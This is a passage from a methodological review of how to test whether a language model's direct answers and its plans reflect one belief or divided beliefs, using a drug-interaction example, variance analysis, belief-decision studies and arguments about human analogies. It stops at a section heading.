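A model's score can vary with the random draw of words, with the wording of the prompt, with the choice of items and with the choice of model. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured three of these. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with 10 versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each combination. A program scored how original the ideas were and counted how many each answer contained. The variation in the scores divides up as follows:

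| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Particular combinations of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs of the same prompt on the same model | 11% | 34% |

Haase and colleagues conclude that a researcher who runs each prompt once risks mistaking sampling noise for an effect of the prompt or the model. The risk is large for the number of ideas, which varied far more across repeated runs of the same prompt than across prompts.

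The percentages themselves shouldn't be carried over to other tests. The 36% for prompts reflects how different the prompts were; one told the model it was the most creative person on the planet. Versions with only small changes, such as new phrasing or spelling errors, did about as well as the original. The study also used only one object, so it can't show how much results vary between items. The variation between repeated runs may come from changes in the company's servers or software as well as from random sampling.

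The variation between items matters a lot in the drug test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without randomness. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning the test would give the same result, but another 100 questions of the same kind could easily reverse the order, because scores near 50% vary by about five questions from one set to the next.

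If the claim is about the model's drug knowledge in general, the analysis has to treat the 100 pairs as a sample. This isn't necessary if the experimenter wants to know only about nitroglycerin and sildenafil, because other drugs are then irrelevant.

The experimenter can estimate the uncertainty in the average gap between questions and plans by adding three terms:

variance of the average gap = V(pairs)/number of pairs + V(wordings)/number of wordings + V(sampling)/number of runs per task

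Suppose the true gap has a standard deviation of 20 points from pair to pair and 10 points from one wording to another. In proportions, the variances are 0.04 and 0.01. The sampling variance of a single question and a single plan, each with an 80% chance of success, is 0.16 + 0.16, or 0.32. The table compares two ways to spend 2,000 runs per task on 100 pairs:

| Design | Pairs | Wordings | Sampling | Standard error of the gap |
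|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 20 runs per pair | 0.0004 | 0.0100 | 0.00016 | 10 points |
| 10 wordings, 2 runs of each per pair | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | 0.00016 | 4 points |

The second design is much more precise than the first and needs no more runs. Even a million runs of the first design would leave a standard error of about 10 points, because they would all use the same wording. None of these terms covers differences between models, so a test of one model supports a conclusion about that model only.

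Using the same pairs in both tasks also helps. An obscure pair tends to lower both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of that shared difficulty. Wang recommends this for comparing two models on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level if we don't account for which problems each one solved. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging repeated runs reduces the required gap to 2 to 4 points. The improvement in the drug test would probably be smaller, because a question and a care plan about the same pair are less alike than two models' attempts at the same problem.

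### What a temperature of zero hides

Setting the temperature to zero reduces sampling noise because the program then always picks the most probable word, but it hides how probable that word was. A model that gives "dangerous" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% will both output "dangerous" every time.

Setting the temperature to zero can turn a small difference between tasks into a complete contradiction. Suppose the model chooses between two letters in both tasks, and gives the safe choice a probability of 55% in the question and 45% in the plan. At an ordinary temperature, the two scores differ by 10 points. At zero, the model makes the safe choice every time in the question and never in the plan.

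Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, found a related distortion when they had four models answer the questions from 14 psychology experiments, 1,000 times per setting. Psychologists often express an effect as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. A difference of half a point on a rating scale is an effect of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 1, but an effect of 10 if it is 0.05. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, the researchers found 12 effects larger than 4, including one of 21.6. The experiments came from a large human replication project in which no effect was above 2. In some cases the models' answers did not vary at all, so the researchers couldn't calculate an effect.

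Saynova and colleagues saw only the spread of the answers change with temperature. However, three effects went from significant in one direction to significant in the other when the temperature changed, which a change in spread alone wouldn't explain. Wang also notes that lowering the temperature can change a model's average score, whereas averaging many runs reduces noise without changing the expected score. At a temperature of 1.5, two of the models gave so many unusable answers that only 5 of the 14 experiments were left. The best temperature for the drug test is usually the one the model will have when people use it.

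Even at temperature zero, many commercial models vary slightly from one query to the next, as Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that rounding alone doesn't fully account for the variation, since a computation on a fixed set of requests can be perfectly repeatable. But companies process many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. A user's answer may therefore depend on how busy the server is. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the program's random draws, doesn't prevent this.

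Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that makes the result independent of the group. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a small open-weight model using this software produced identical output in 1,000 runs, though the system processed text about 61.5% more slowly. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that the rounding differences change the probabilities, so they could also affect results at higher temperatures.

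These differences are tiny, but they matter when two words are almost equally probable, because the model may pick the other one and continue from there. This is more likely to happen in a long text. If each word had a 0.1% chance of changing, a one-word answer would almost always stay the same, while a 500-word plan would change somewhere in about 39% of runs. So even at a temperature of zero, task B could look less stable than task A for reasons unrelated to drugs.

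Ong (2024) warns in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* that companies also update their models, and old versions may disappear. An experimenter who runs all the questions in March and all the plans in April could be comparing two different models. Alternating between the tasks avoids this.

### Answers that share a reasoning text

The standard error of 0.13 assumes that the runs are independent. To save money, an experimenter might have the model write its reasoning once and then draw several answers from the same text. If the reasoning mentions the interaction between nitroglycerin and sildenafil, all the answers will probably be right, so the later ones add little information.

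The intraclass correlation measures how similar answers from the same text are, from 0 if they are no more alike than any others to 1 if they are identical. For k answers per text and an intraclass correlation of ρ,

effective number of answers = total number / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Suppose an experimenter draws five answers from each of 10 reasoning texts, and ρ, the correlation between answers from the same text, is 0.5, close to what one experiment with shared reasoning found. The 50 answers are then equivalent to about 17 independent ones. An analysis that treats all 50 as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √3, so a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time will give them about 26% of the time. Drawing more answers from the same 10 texts hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 20 independent answers. Adding 10 new texts with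 five answers each would double the effective number.

Asking about many drug pairs in one conversation creates a similar dependence between answers. Conde and colleagues recommend a new query for every item. They suggest that researchers who want to ask about a whole list at once try it in two different orders. If the two sets of ratings correlate at less than 0.96, earlier answers have probably influenced later ones, or the items are too similar for the ratings to separate them reliably.

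### A minimal analysis plan

For the drug test, a researcher could plan the analysis as follows.

1. Before running anything, write down the main comparison, which is the average difference between questions and plans over all 100 pairs, and the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Name any individual pairs of special interest now, since choosing them later invites regression to the mean.

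2. Write ten wordings of each task and run every pair twice with each, in a new conversation every time. Use the model's normal temperature, alternate between the tasks, and record the model's version, the settings and the dates.

3. Calculate the difference between the two scores for each pair, then average the differences. Estimate the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on random resamples of both the pairs and the wordings. If several answers share a reasoning text, average them first and count them as one.

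4. Use these runs only to find suspicious pairs, and test the pairs with new ones. If ten pairs look suspicious, run each of them 100 more times per task, spread over the ten wordings. The sampling error of the difference falls to about 6 points, and a gap of 16 points passes even after a correction for ten tests.

5. Compare the gap for each of those pairs with the gaps for control hazards such as allergies, using a test of the difference. If the experiment involves ablations or changes to the prompt, compare them with random changes of the same size.

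6. Report all 100 pairs, including those where the model did better in its plans than in its answers. Such pairs show how large a gap chance and ordinary differences between items can produce.

7. If a gap remains, use state-trace analysis to check whether a single underlying quantity could produce it.

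## Testing whether one belief state explains all the answers

State-trace analysis can show that a single quantity is enough to explain why a model's answers to questions differ from its plans, but it doesn't identify that quantity. The most obvious candidate is a degree of belief. Suppose the model is 70% confident that two drugs are dangerous together, and it responds in each task based on that confidence, with some random error and a level of caution specific to the task. It could then warn about the pair in one task and prescribe it in the other with only one belief about it. Anyone who claims that a model's beliefs are divided has to show that this simpler explanation fails.

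### A formula with one degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this account into a statistical model and tested it. They use z for the language model's degree of belief that something is true, from 0 to 1, and treat it as a latent variable, which they infer from several answers. For a question with two possible answers, such as whether to accept a bet, they assume that

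logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

Here a = 1 means that the model acts, for example by accepting the bet, and logit(z) is the log-odds, log(z/(1 − z)). Each question has its own α and β, but all questions about the same case share one z. Together, α and β determine the question's decision threshold, which is the value of z at which the model is equally likely to act or not:

threshold = logistic(−α/β)

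With a large β, the model nearly always acts when z is above the threshold and almost never when it is below, while with a small β its choices near the threshold are close to random. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so a stronger belief can't make the model less likely to act. Without some such restriction, one number could encode any pattern of answers, and a good fit would be weak evidence that a single belief state explains them.

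The study tested nine models, from the small open-weight Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In one domain, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In another, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players are secretly werewolves, and judges whether a particular player is one. In the third, it predicts which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average response.

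Each case had 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decisions formed matched sets. For example, one prompt told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%, another made missing the disease twice as bad as a needless screening, and a third offered a bet that gained 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. A model that minimizes expected loss or maximizes expected points should screen in the first two and take the bet in the third whenever z is above one third.

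Smolin and Wilder used most of the cases to estimate α and β for each question. For each remaining case, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. They scored the predictions with a concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and those for less capable models scored much lower. For the strongest models, the formula also worked on a kind of decision or a domain that it had not been fitted to, which would be surprising if the model followed an unrelated rule for each.

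Adding a second latent number, so that decisions could depend partly on a different state from the stated probabilities, barely changed the predictions in any of the 27 combinations of model and domain. This suggests that the weaker models' answers fit badly because they are noisy, not because two beliefs produced them. But in this comparison, Smolin and Wilder predicted each answer from the other 15. If a separate belief guided all 13 decisions, a formula with one number could still predict any of them from the other 12. Predicting decisions from the probability answers alone is a better test, because those predictions would fail if a separate belief guided the decisions.

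Even that test can miss a division that affects only some cases. Suppose the concordance for a yes-or-no decision would be 0.95 if the model had one belief about each case, but in 16% of cases its decisions follow an unrelated belief. The concordance would fall only to about 0.88, well within the published range. A researcher who suspects a division in 16 of 100 drug pairs therefore has to retest those pairs rather than rely on the average fit.

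### A refused bet with only one belief

Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that two drugs are dangerous together, then refuses a bet in which it would gain 2 points if they are and lose 1 point if they aren't. Accepting would gain 0.8 points on average (2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4). The refusal seems to show a second belief, that the probability is below one third.

Under the formula, excessive caution about bets could also explain the refusal. If α is −5.5 and β is 4 for this bet, the threshold is about 80%, so with z at 0.6 the model accepts only 2% of the time. If α were 2.8, the threshold would be about one third, as the payoffs imply, and the model would accept 99% of the time with the same belief.

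An experimenter can compare these explanations by offering the same bet on several pairs:

| Stated probability of danger | One belief, 80% threshold | Separate belief for bets |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | accepts | refuses |
| 70% | refuses | accepts |
| 60% | refuses | refuses |
| 40% | refuses | accepts |

In the middle column, a single cut-off separates the accepted bets from the refused ones. No cut-off does so in the last column, and if that pattern persists over repeated runs, one belief with a shifted threshold can't explain it. The comparison would not detect a separate belief that was always a scaled-down copy of the stated one, because it would produce the same bets as a higher threshold. However, such a belief would contain no information about the drugs beyond what is already in the stated probability.

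Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often had a higher belief threshold for accepting a bet than for following an equivalent instruction. They note that risk aversion could explain this. In the strongest model, the three versions of a decision had nearly the same threshold.

A betting question can also fail to measure belief. According to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4o gave odds of 1:1 in 81% of cases when asked for fair odds on its own answers. Those odds imply 50% confidence, but the model had probably misunderstood the question. Bets can work better when the model chooses the stake. In the pilot experiment described in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models were right about 99% of the time when they staked at least 40,000 fictional coins, and much less often when they staked small amounts.

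### Bets against stated beliefs

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Smolin and Wilder. They asked seven models for the probability of future events in 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate prompt, each model had to bet on the same event at a price based on the site's forecast. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet on it if the price implies 45%. No model bet in the direction of its stated belief more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against it more than half the time.

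Two checks show that the bets were far from random, which makes this result harder to dismiss. When the models bet on a fair coin at prices that implied a 25% or 75% chance of heads, six of the seven always chose the right side. The direction of each model's bets also correlated at roughly 0.85 to 0.90 between two payoff rules.

But the betting prompt gives the model information that the first question doesn't. It states the market's probability and tells the model to form its own estimate before betting, so the bet may reflect a new estimate. Suppose a model first says 30%, then sees a market price of 45% and moves halfway towards it, to 37.5%. It should still bet against the event, but a smaller error would now reverse the bet. If its estimates typically vary by 10 points, the chance that one falls above the price rises from about 7% to 23%.

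Random error can't explain why a model would bet against its stated belief more than half the time. One possible cause is that the betting prompt Pal and colleagues print includes a worked example in which the bettor chooses "Yes". A model that copied the example would often contradict itself if its stated probabilities were mostly below the market's. The coin-toss check couldn't detect this problem because its prompt gave one example for each side. Reversing the betting example so that the bettor chooses "No" would show whether it affects the model's bets.

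### Information that a stated probability leaves out

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked whether a model's decision helps predict the truth once its stated probability is known. If the stated probability sums up everything the model has inferred about a patient's illness, the decision should add nothing. They tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. In all 16 combinations of model setup and task, the decision added some information.

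Adding the decision often improved predictions only slightly. It reduced squared error by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 at high effort and 15% for Llama, and in several combinations it gave no improvement. In most of the 16 combinations, the decisions shifted as expected when the stated probability rose, and only one combination clearly violated this pattern.

A model's decisions can contain information missing from its reported confidence even if it has only one belief about each case. For example, a model might be 45% confident that some patients are ill and 55% confident about others, but report 50% for all of them and diagnose only the second group. Only the diagnoses would then show which patients it considers more likely to be ill. Yamin and colleagues tested whether a single report captures the belief, whereas Smolin and Wilder infer the belief from many answers. Wilder worked on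 both papers, and the results are compatible.

Smolin and Wilder also checked whether decisions contained information about the truth beyond the z they had inferred, and found little for capable models. This check is lenient because they inferred z from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) found that the reasons models gave for their choices only partly matched the choices themselves. Models chose between two options, such as two drugs, that were each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. A simple formula fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones, but the attribute a model named as decisive matched the formula's in only 61.0% of cases. The 61.0% figure may overstate how well the models can report their reasons, because often only one or two attributes favour the chosen option.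 By a rough calculation, naming one of those at random would match the formula's attribute about half the time or more.

A model's beliefs can also be inconsistent with each other even if it has only one belief about each event. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts on 14 related questions about a stock were inconsistent enough to guarantee a profit to someone betting against them, averaging about 0.2% of the amount staked. Separate fragments could cause such inconsistencies, but so could small errors in each forecast.

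### Capability, prompts or analysis

The three studies of beliefs and decisions differ in several ways that could explain their conclusions:

| | Pal and colleagues | Yamin and colleagues | Smolin and Wilder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Extra evidence in the decision prompt | market price | none | none |
| What counts as consistent | each bet follows the stated probability | decisions add nothing to the stated probability | one inferred number predicts the answers |
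| Result | frequent contradictions | mostly small discrepancies | good fit for capable models |

Capability clearly matters, since Smolin and Wilder gave all nine models the same prompts and the stronger ones fitted much better, but it may not explain everything. Among the seven models that Pal and colleagues tested, those that forecast more accurately tended to bet more consistently, with rank correlations from 0.11 to 0.64. None of these correlations was statistically significant, which would require about 0.79 with seven models.

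The choice of analysis matters because Pal and colleagues count every bet on the wrong side of the market price as a contradiction, while Smolin and Wilder let each question have its own threshold. A model that is too cautious about bets would fail the first test but could pass the second. Differences in the prompts probably explain much of the remaining difference between the studies' results, but only a new experiment can settle this. Researchers could give GPT-5.6 Terra the Metaculus questions, ask for its probability both with and without the market price, and apply both analyses to its bets.

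### Compartments that form in training

*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that language models can form compartments. A language model receives each token as a number. Howe and Wingate created up to eight copies of the vocabulary, gave each token a different number in each copy, and divided English text among the copies. The grammar and facts were the same throughout, so a model could in principle learn them once and use them for every copy.

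Models with several copies of the same vocabulary mostly failed to share what they learned across the copies. At one point in training, a model with eight copies needed five times as many steps as a model with one vocabulary to predict text equally well. Models with more copies also ended up predicting text less well, at sizes from 1.1 million to about a billion parameters. Howe and Wingate conclude that the models were learning parallel representations of the same thing. The disadvantage disappeared when every copy of a word started training with the same internal values, so a shared solution existed that ordinary training didn't find.

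They then trained models on passages that appeared twice, in two different copies of the vocabulary. The models learned to translate between copies almost perfectly, but with few copies this hardly improved their predictions of ordinary text. With eight copies, the models began to share what they had learned across copies once there were enough translated passages. For the billion-parameter model, these passages had to make up half of the training data. So a model can learn how two bodies of information correspond and still fail to combine them.

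Another experiment looks more like the drug test. Howe and Wingate trained small models on facts about 15,000 invented people, written as biographies, as questions and answers, or as both. Models trained only on biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts when completing a biography. Models trained on both formats answered nearly all the questions correctly but recalled only 18.8% of the same facts when completing a biography. Giving the two formats separate vocabularies raised recall in biographies to 51.5%, which suggests the formats had been competing for limited space.

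These models had only 35 million parameters, and Howe and Wingate chose enough people to fill their capacity. They acknowledge that compartments might disappear in larger models. Most of their results come from a single training run per condition. The copied vocabularies also remove nearly every clue that the texts are related. However, they cite Calderon and colleagues, who found that frontier models can recite many facts in a passage resembling Wikipedia but not when answering a question.

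Every copy of the vocabulary contained the same kind of information, so these parallel representations are not yet contradictory beliefs. A researcher could create a contradiction by training a model on leaflets that describe two invented drugs as dangerous together and case reports that describe the combination as safe. Applying Smolin and Wilder's method to this model would show whether the method can detect two beliefs when they exist. Without this check, it is hard to know how far a good fit with one number rules out two beliefs.

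### The model, the conversation or a persona

The argument so far assumes that a model has the same beliefs in every conversation. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For 30 cases in each domain, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning about the event, then sampled five probability estimates from each. In a typical domain, about half of the variation between estimates for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

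A follow-up with 20 pieces of reasoning per case used a model's probability estimates to predict its decisions, and its decisions to predict its estimates. Predictions were generally better when the estimate and the decision came from the same reasoning, but they were usually still better than chance when the reasoning differed. Conversations with one model therefore seem to start with similar beliefs that diverge as the model reasons.

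Because the experimenter runs tasks A and B in separate conversations, a contradiction between them may come from chance differences in reasoning. The model might reason its way to 80% confidence in a danger in one conversation and 30% in the other, just as two pharmacists with the same training might disagree, without having a divided belief in either conversation. Averaging over many conversations should cancel out these chance differences, but if the model's parameters produce the division, the gap should remain.

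A belief could also belong to a persona, a character that the model adopts across many conversations. Smolin and Wilder mention this possibility but do not test it. An experimenter could have the model answer questions and write plans as a cautious pharmacist in some conversations and as a hurried junior doctor in others. If answers and plans agree within each persona but differ between personas, a care plan might contradict a direct answer only because the two prompts evoked different characters. Giving both tasks the same persona should then remove the contradiction.

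Beliefs can change within a conversation too. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that a model's probabilities drift at first when it answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. To find contradictory beliefs in a single conversation, the experimenter should copy the conversation at one point and ask each question in a separate copy.

### What the 16 prompts leave untested

All 16 of Smolin and Wilder's prompts ask the model to reason before it answers. Nearly all of them name the event, kidney disease, and the others make it obvious. The model can therefore estimate the probability of the disease each time and apply whatever rule the prompt gives. A single probability may predict all the answers because every prompt leads the model to work it out.

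A care plan is different because it doesn't prompt the model to consider whether two drugs interact. Egan's friend in the power cut would have passed a 16-question test on whether the computer could run without electricity, but made the mistake of not thinking of the question. Smolin and Wilder's prompts also contain most of the evidence about each case, such as the patient's age and medical history, so the prompts hardly test whether a model retrieves the same stored fact in different situations.

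For the drug test, an experimenter could extend the formula to allow for dangers that the model never considers:

Pr(plan avoids the danger | z) = n × logistic(α + β · logit(z))

Here n is the probability that the model considers the interaction while planning. This assumes, for simplicity, that the model avoids the danger only when it considers the interaction. If n is 0.6, the plans will miss at least 40% of the dangers, even if the model is almost certain of every one. Plans that never mention the interaction are therefore poor evidence of a second belief. It would be much harder to explain with one belief state why a model repeatedly considers combining nitroglycerin and sildenafil in its plans, dismisses the combination as safe for that patient, and calls it dangerous when asked directly about the same patient.

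## Judging whether the analogy with humans counts as evidence

Suppose an experimenter finds a model that keeps dismissing a danger in its plans but acknowledging it in its answers. The experimenter could argue by analogy that the model's beliefs are probably divided, because divided beliefs cause this pattern in people. This argument works only if the pattern has the same cause in both.

### When a shared pattern suggests a shared cause

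In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing how compounds similar in structure to morphine affected spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might share morphine's other effects, and later tests showed that it was a good painkiller (Bartha, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013). The guess was reasonable because the drugs had similar structures and morphine was the only other known cause of the curved tail. If dozens of unrelated drugs had also made tails curve, the observation would have been very weak evidence.

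Some similarities are not evidence of further similarities. Bartha repeats an example in which the relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this gives us no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so. Similarly, people and language models both write fluent English, but this has no obvious bearing on why a plan contradicts an answer.

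The philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies in two columns, so that similarities run across the table and causes run down it. For the drug test, the table might look like this:

| | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | What they say and do can disagree about one fact | Its answers and plans can disagree about one fact |
| Similarity | A change of context can change their answer | A change of context can change its answer |
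| Difference | They usually remember earlier questions | It starts each conversation afresh |
| Difference | They learned partly by acting in the world | It learned mostly from text |
| Cause of the disagreement | Divided belief, according to some philosophers | Unknown |

Hesse set three conditions for a good analogy in science. The two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally connected to the inferred feature in the first case, and the cases must not differ in anything essential to that connection.

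The drug test meets the first requirement, but the second is a problem because the cause is disputed even in people. Participants in the warehouse-fire experiment may have mentioned the paint only because they had no other explanation of the fire. An analogy can't make the conclusion about models more certain than the explanation of the human cases. If a researcher is 50% confident that divided belief explains the human pattern, and 40% confident that, if it does, it also operates in the model, the analogy supports only 20% confidence that divided belief operates in the model.

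It is also unclear which differences between humans and language models are essential. A person who notices two conflicting beliefs can correct one and remember the correction. A language model can make the same correction but ordinarily loses it when the conversation ends. If the ability to revise beliefs is part of how human fragments form and survive, this difference matters a great deal. Pietsch argues in *A causal approach to analogy* that an analogy is sound if the differences between the two cases are causally irrelevant, which nobody has shown for humans and language models.

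Bartha thinks Hesse's causal requirement is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour and its crooked path. Pointed metal attracted the electricity, so he predicted that it would attract lightning too. He did not know the cause, but the argument was good enough to support his conclusion, "Let the experiment be made." The analogy between people and models can justify an experiment in the same way, even if it is too weak to establish the result.

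In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton reviews Hesse's and Bartha's accounts and argues that no general template can separate good analogies from bad ones. On his view, whether an analogy is good depends on facts about the particular subject. For language models, the most important of these facts is probably that they learned from human text.

### Patterns that a model can copy

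Google's language model LaMDA produced descriptions of its own feelings. In an essay excerpted by York University's news site, YFile (2023), the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch argue that these descriptions are poor evidence that LaMDA feels anything, because the training data is full of descriptions that people found believable. The model can produce them without any intent to deceive, by generating what a person might write in reply to the same prompt.

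In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch compares behavioural evidence from language models with research on animals. If a mouse behaves as though it has feelings, the best explanation is usually that it does, since a mouse hasn't learned what people find persuasive. When a language model behaves the same way, another likely explanation is that it has learned what people find persuasive.

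Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

odds after the result = odds before × p(pattern | divided belief) / p(pattern | no divided belief)

Suppose a researcher is initially 10% confident that a subject's belief is divided, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that divided belief would produce the pattern 80% of the time. If subjects without divided belief show the pattern only 5% of the time, observing it raises the odds to 16 to 9, or 64%. If the subject could have learned the pattern from text, so that it appears 40% of the time without divided belief, observing it raises the odds only to 2 to 9, or about 18%.

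A model could learn the drug pattern by predicting what different kinds of writers would write. Leaflets and exam answers describe the pair as dangerous, but some care plans in the training data may come from doctors who overlooked or dismissed the danger. The model will then warn against the combination in one format and prescribe it in the other. It doesn't need to believe that the combination is safe, just as an actor playing a careless doctor doesn't need to believe it.

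Copying is a less plausible explanation when nothing in human text would lead anyone to expect the result. Andrews and Birch consider a model that keeps returning to its own feelings whatever the prompt, even when asked to write an advertisement. Repeating a famous human experiment, such as the warehouse-fire study, is therefore a poor way to test for divided belief. Researchers could instead discover a new effect in people, keep it unpublished, and then look for it in the model.

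Birch also recommends looking for markers in the computation that produces a model's behaviour. Ablation results are evidence of this kind, and a model can't learn to produce them from text as directly as it can learn answers. Copying can still make these results harder to interpret, for example when a model completes a passage from an outdated textbook.

In *To understand sentience in AI first understand it in animals*, a commentary on an article by Birch and Andrews, Evers complains that they say too little about the change of material from carbon to silicon. For divided belief, the material seems less important than the training, because training on human text supplies a specific alternative cause of the pattern and silicon by itself doesn't.

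### Whether to use human tests at all

Some researchers would stop giving human psychological tests to AI altogether and want tests designed for AI instead. Psychologists calibrate a human test on a particular human population, so a score has no established meaning for anything outside that population. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (2024) warns that a model will always give some response to a questionnaire, and a researcher can always average the responses into a score for, say, psychopathy, even if the model has nothing that corresponds to the trait.

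Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, take a milder position. They identify five assumptions that researchers carry over from people to language models, including that benchmarks meant for humans are the right way to evaluate models. They accept that such assumptions are often useful, but think that relying on them stops researchers from exploring alternatives. Bartha's entry describes a precedent from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms produced light much as tuning forks produce sound, so they searched the spectra for the frequency patterns of a vibrating fork. Quantum theory later provided the real explanation, which was entirely different.

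The case for abandoning human tests is strongest for questionnaires. It is weaker for the drug test, because whether two drugs are dangerous together doesn't depend on who answers. The part of the drug test that comes from psychology is the inference from a mismatch to a divided belief, and researchers would have to justify that inference in a test designed for AI too.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) would keep the human concepts but require much more evidence for applying them. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure, and philosophers of psychology have three main accounts of it. On Borsboom's causal account, the property must exist and differences in it must cause differences in the scores. Messick and Kane ask whether the evidence justifies a particular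 interpretation or use of the scores. Cronbach and Meehl define a property by its place in a network of relations to other properties and to observable results. Freiesleben prefers this last account for language models.

His procedure has four steps. Researchers first write down the network, including which abilities should be related and which shouldn't. In people, for example, reasoning correlates with working memory but is largely independent of emotional intelligence. They then build tests for the individual tasks and check that different tests of the same task agree. Next they check whether the scores of many models show the expected relations. Finally, they resolve any conflict between the network and the data.

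If a model has divided beliefs about drugs, the network might predict that the drug pairs the model combines in its own plans are also the pairs it orders through a tool and fails to notice in a colleague's plan. These failures should correlate only weakly with how often the model misses a penicillin allergy in the same patient histories. If they correlate with missed allergies as strongly as they do with each other, the experimenter has probably measured careless planning.

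The last and hardest step is deciding what to revise when the data don't fit the network. Either the tests are bad or the network is wrong for language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature. He also accepts that the network for models may end up different from the human one, and that changing the network changes the meaning of the term. This is a problem for the argument by analogy, because if researchers have to revise the network substantially before a model fits it, they can still call the result "divided belief", but they are no longer attributing to the model what they attribute to people.

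Freiesleben considers the causal account too demanding because research on models' internal mechanisms has succeeded mainly with narrow behaviours and not with broad abilities such as reasoning. But a belief about one pair of drugs is narrow, so the account seems more practical here. The account is also hard to avoid, because the claim that two states guide a model's answers and plans is causal, and correlations alone can't establish it. A hospital, however, could settle for Messick and Kane's question of whether good answers justify trusting the plans, which it can answer without deciding what the model believes.

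### The opposite bias

Researchers determined not to treat models as people can make the opposite mistake of concluding too readily that a model lacks an ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two forms of this mistake. One is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability, when something else may have caused the failure. The other, which the paper calls mechanistic chauvinism, is to deny that a model has an ability because it works differently from a person. For example, a model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no human uses that method.

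They illustrate the first mistake with a dispute over sentences in which other clauses separate a subject from its verb. People did better than language models at making the verb agree with its subject. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When Lampinen gave models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better.

Another of their examples shows how a model can appear to contradict itself because it hasn't finished computing. Huginn-0125 is an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal computation as many times as the researcher chooses. It had to complete a sentence about someone who wanted to put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because something was too big. With few repetitions it preferred "jars", and with more it preferred "glow sticks", the correct answer. An experimenter who used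 few repetitions in one task and many in another would get opposite answers, but could explain them without assuming that the model held two beliefs about what was too big.

Two separate processes can also conflict within one network. Researchers trained small models on modular addition, which works like a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. A model could learn a general method while still retaining memorized answers to particular sums, and those answers could interfere with the method until further training removed them. This looks more like a division than the glow-stick case does, although the network is very unlike a human mind.

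Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, since those are the ones we know. They want researchers to use these abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as conditions a model must meet. Comparisons can also assume that people perform better than they do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls this tendency "anthropofabulation" and warns against excusing people's errors as slips while counting a model's errors as proof of incompetence.

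Their warning against chauvinism doesn't support the argument by analogy, because it only removes a bad reason for rejecting the conclusion. The lack of a brain is a chauvinistic reason to doubt that a model's belief is divided, but the possibility that text or unfinished computation could produce the same answers is not.

### Evidence from personality tests

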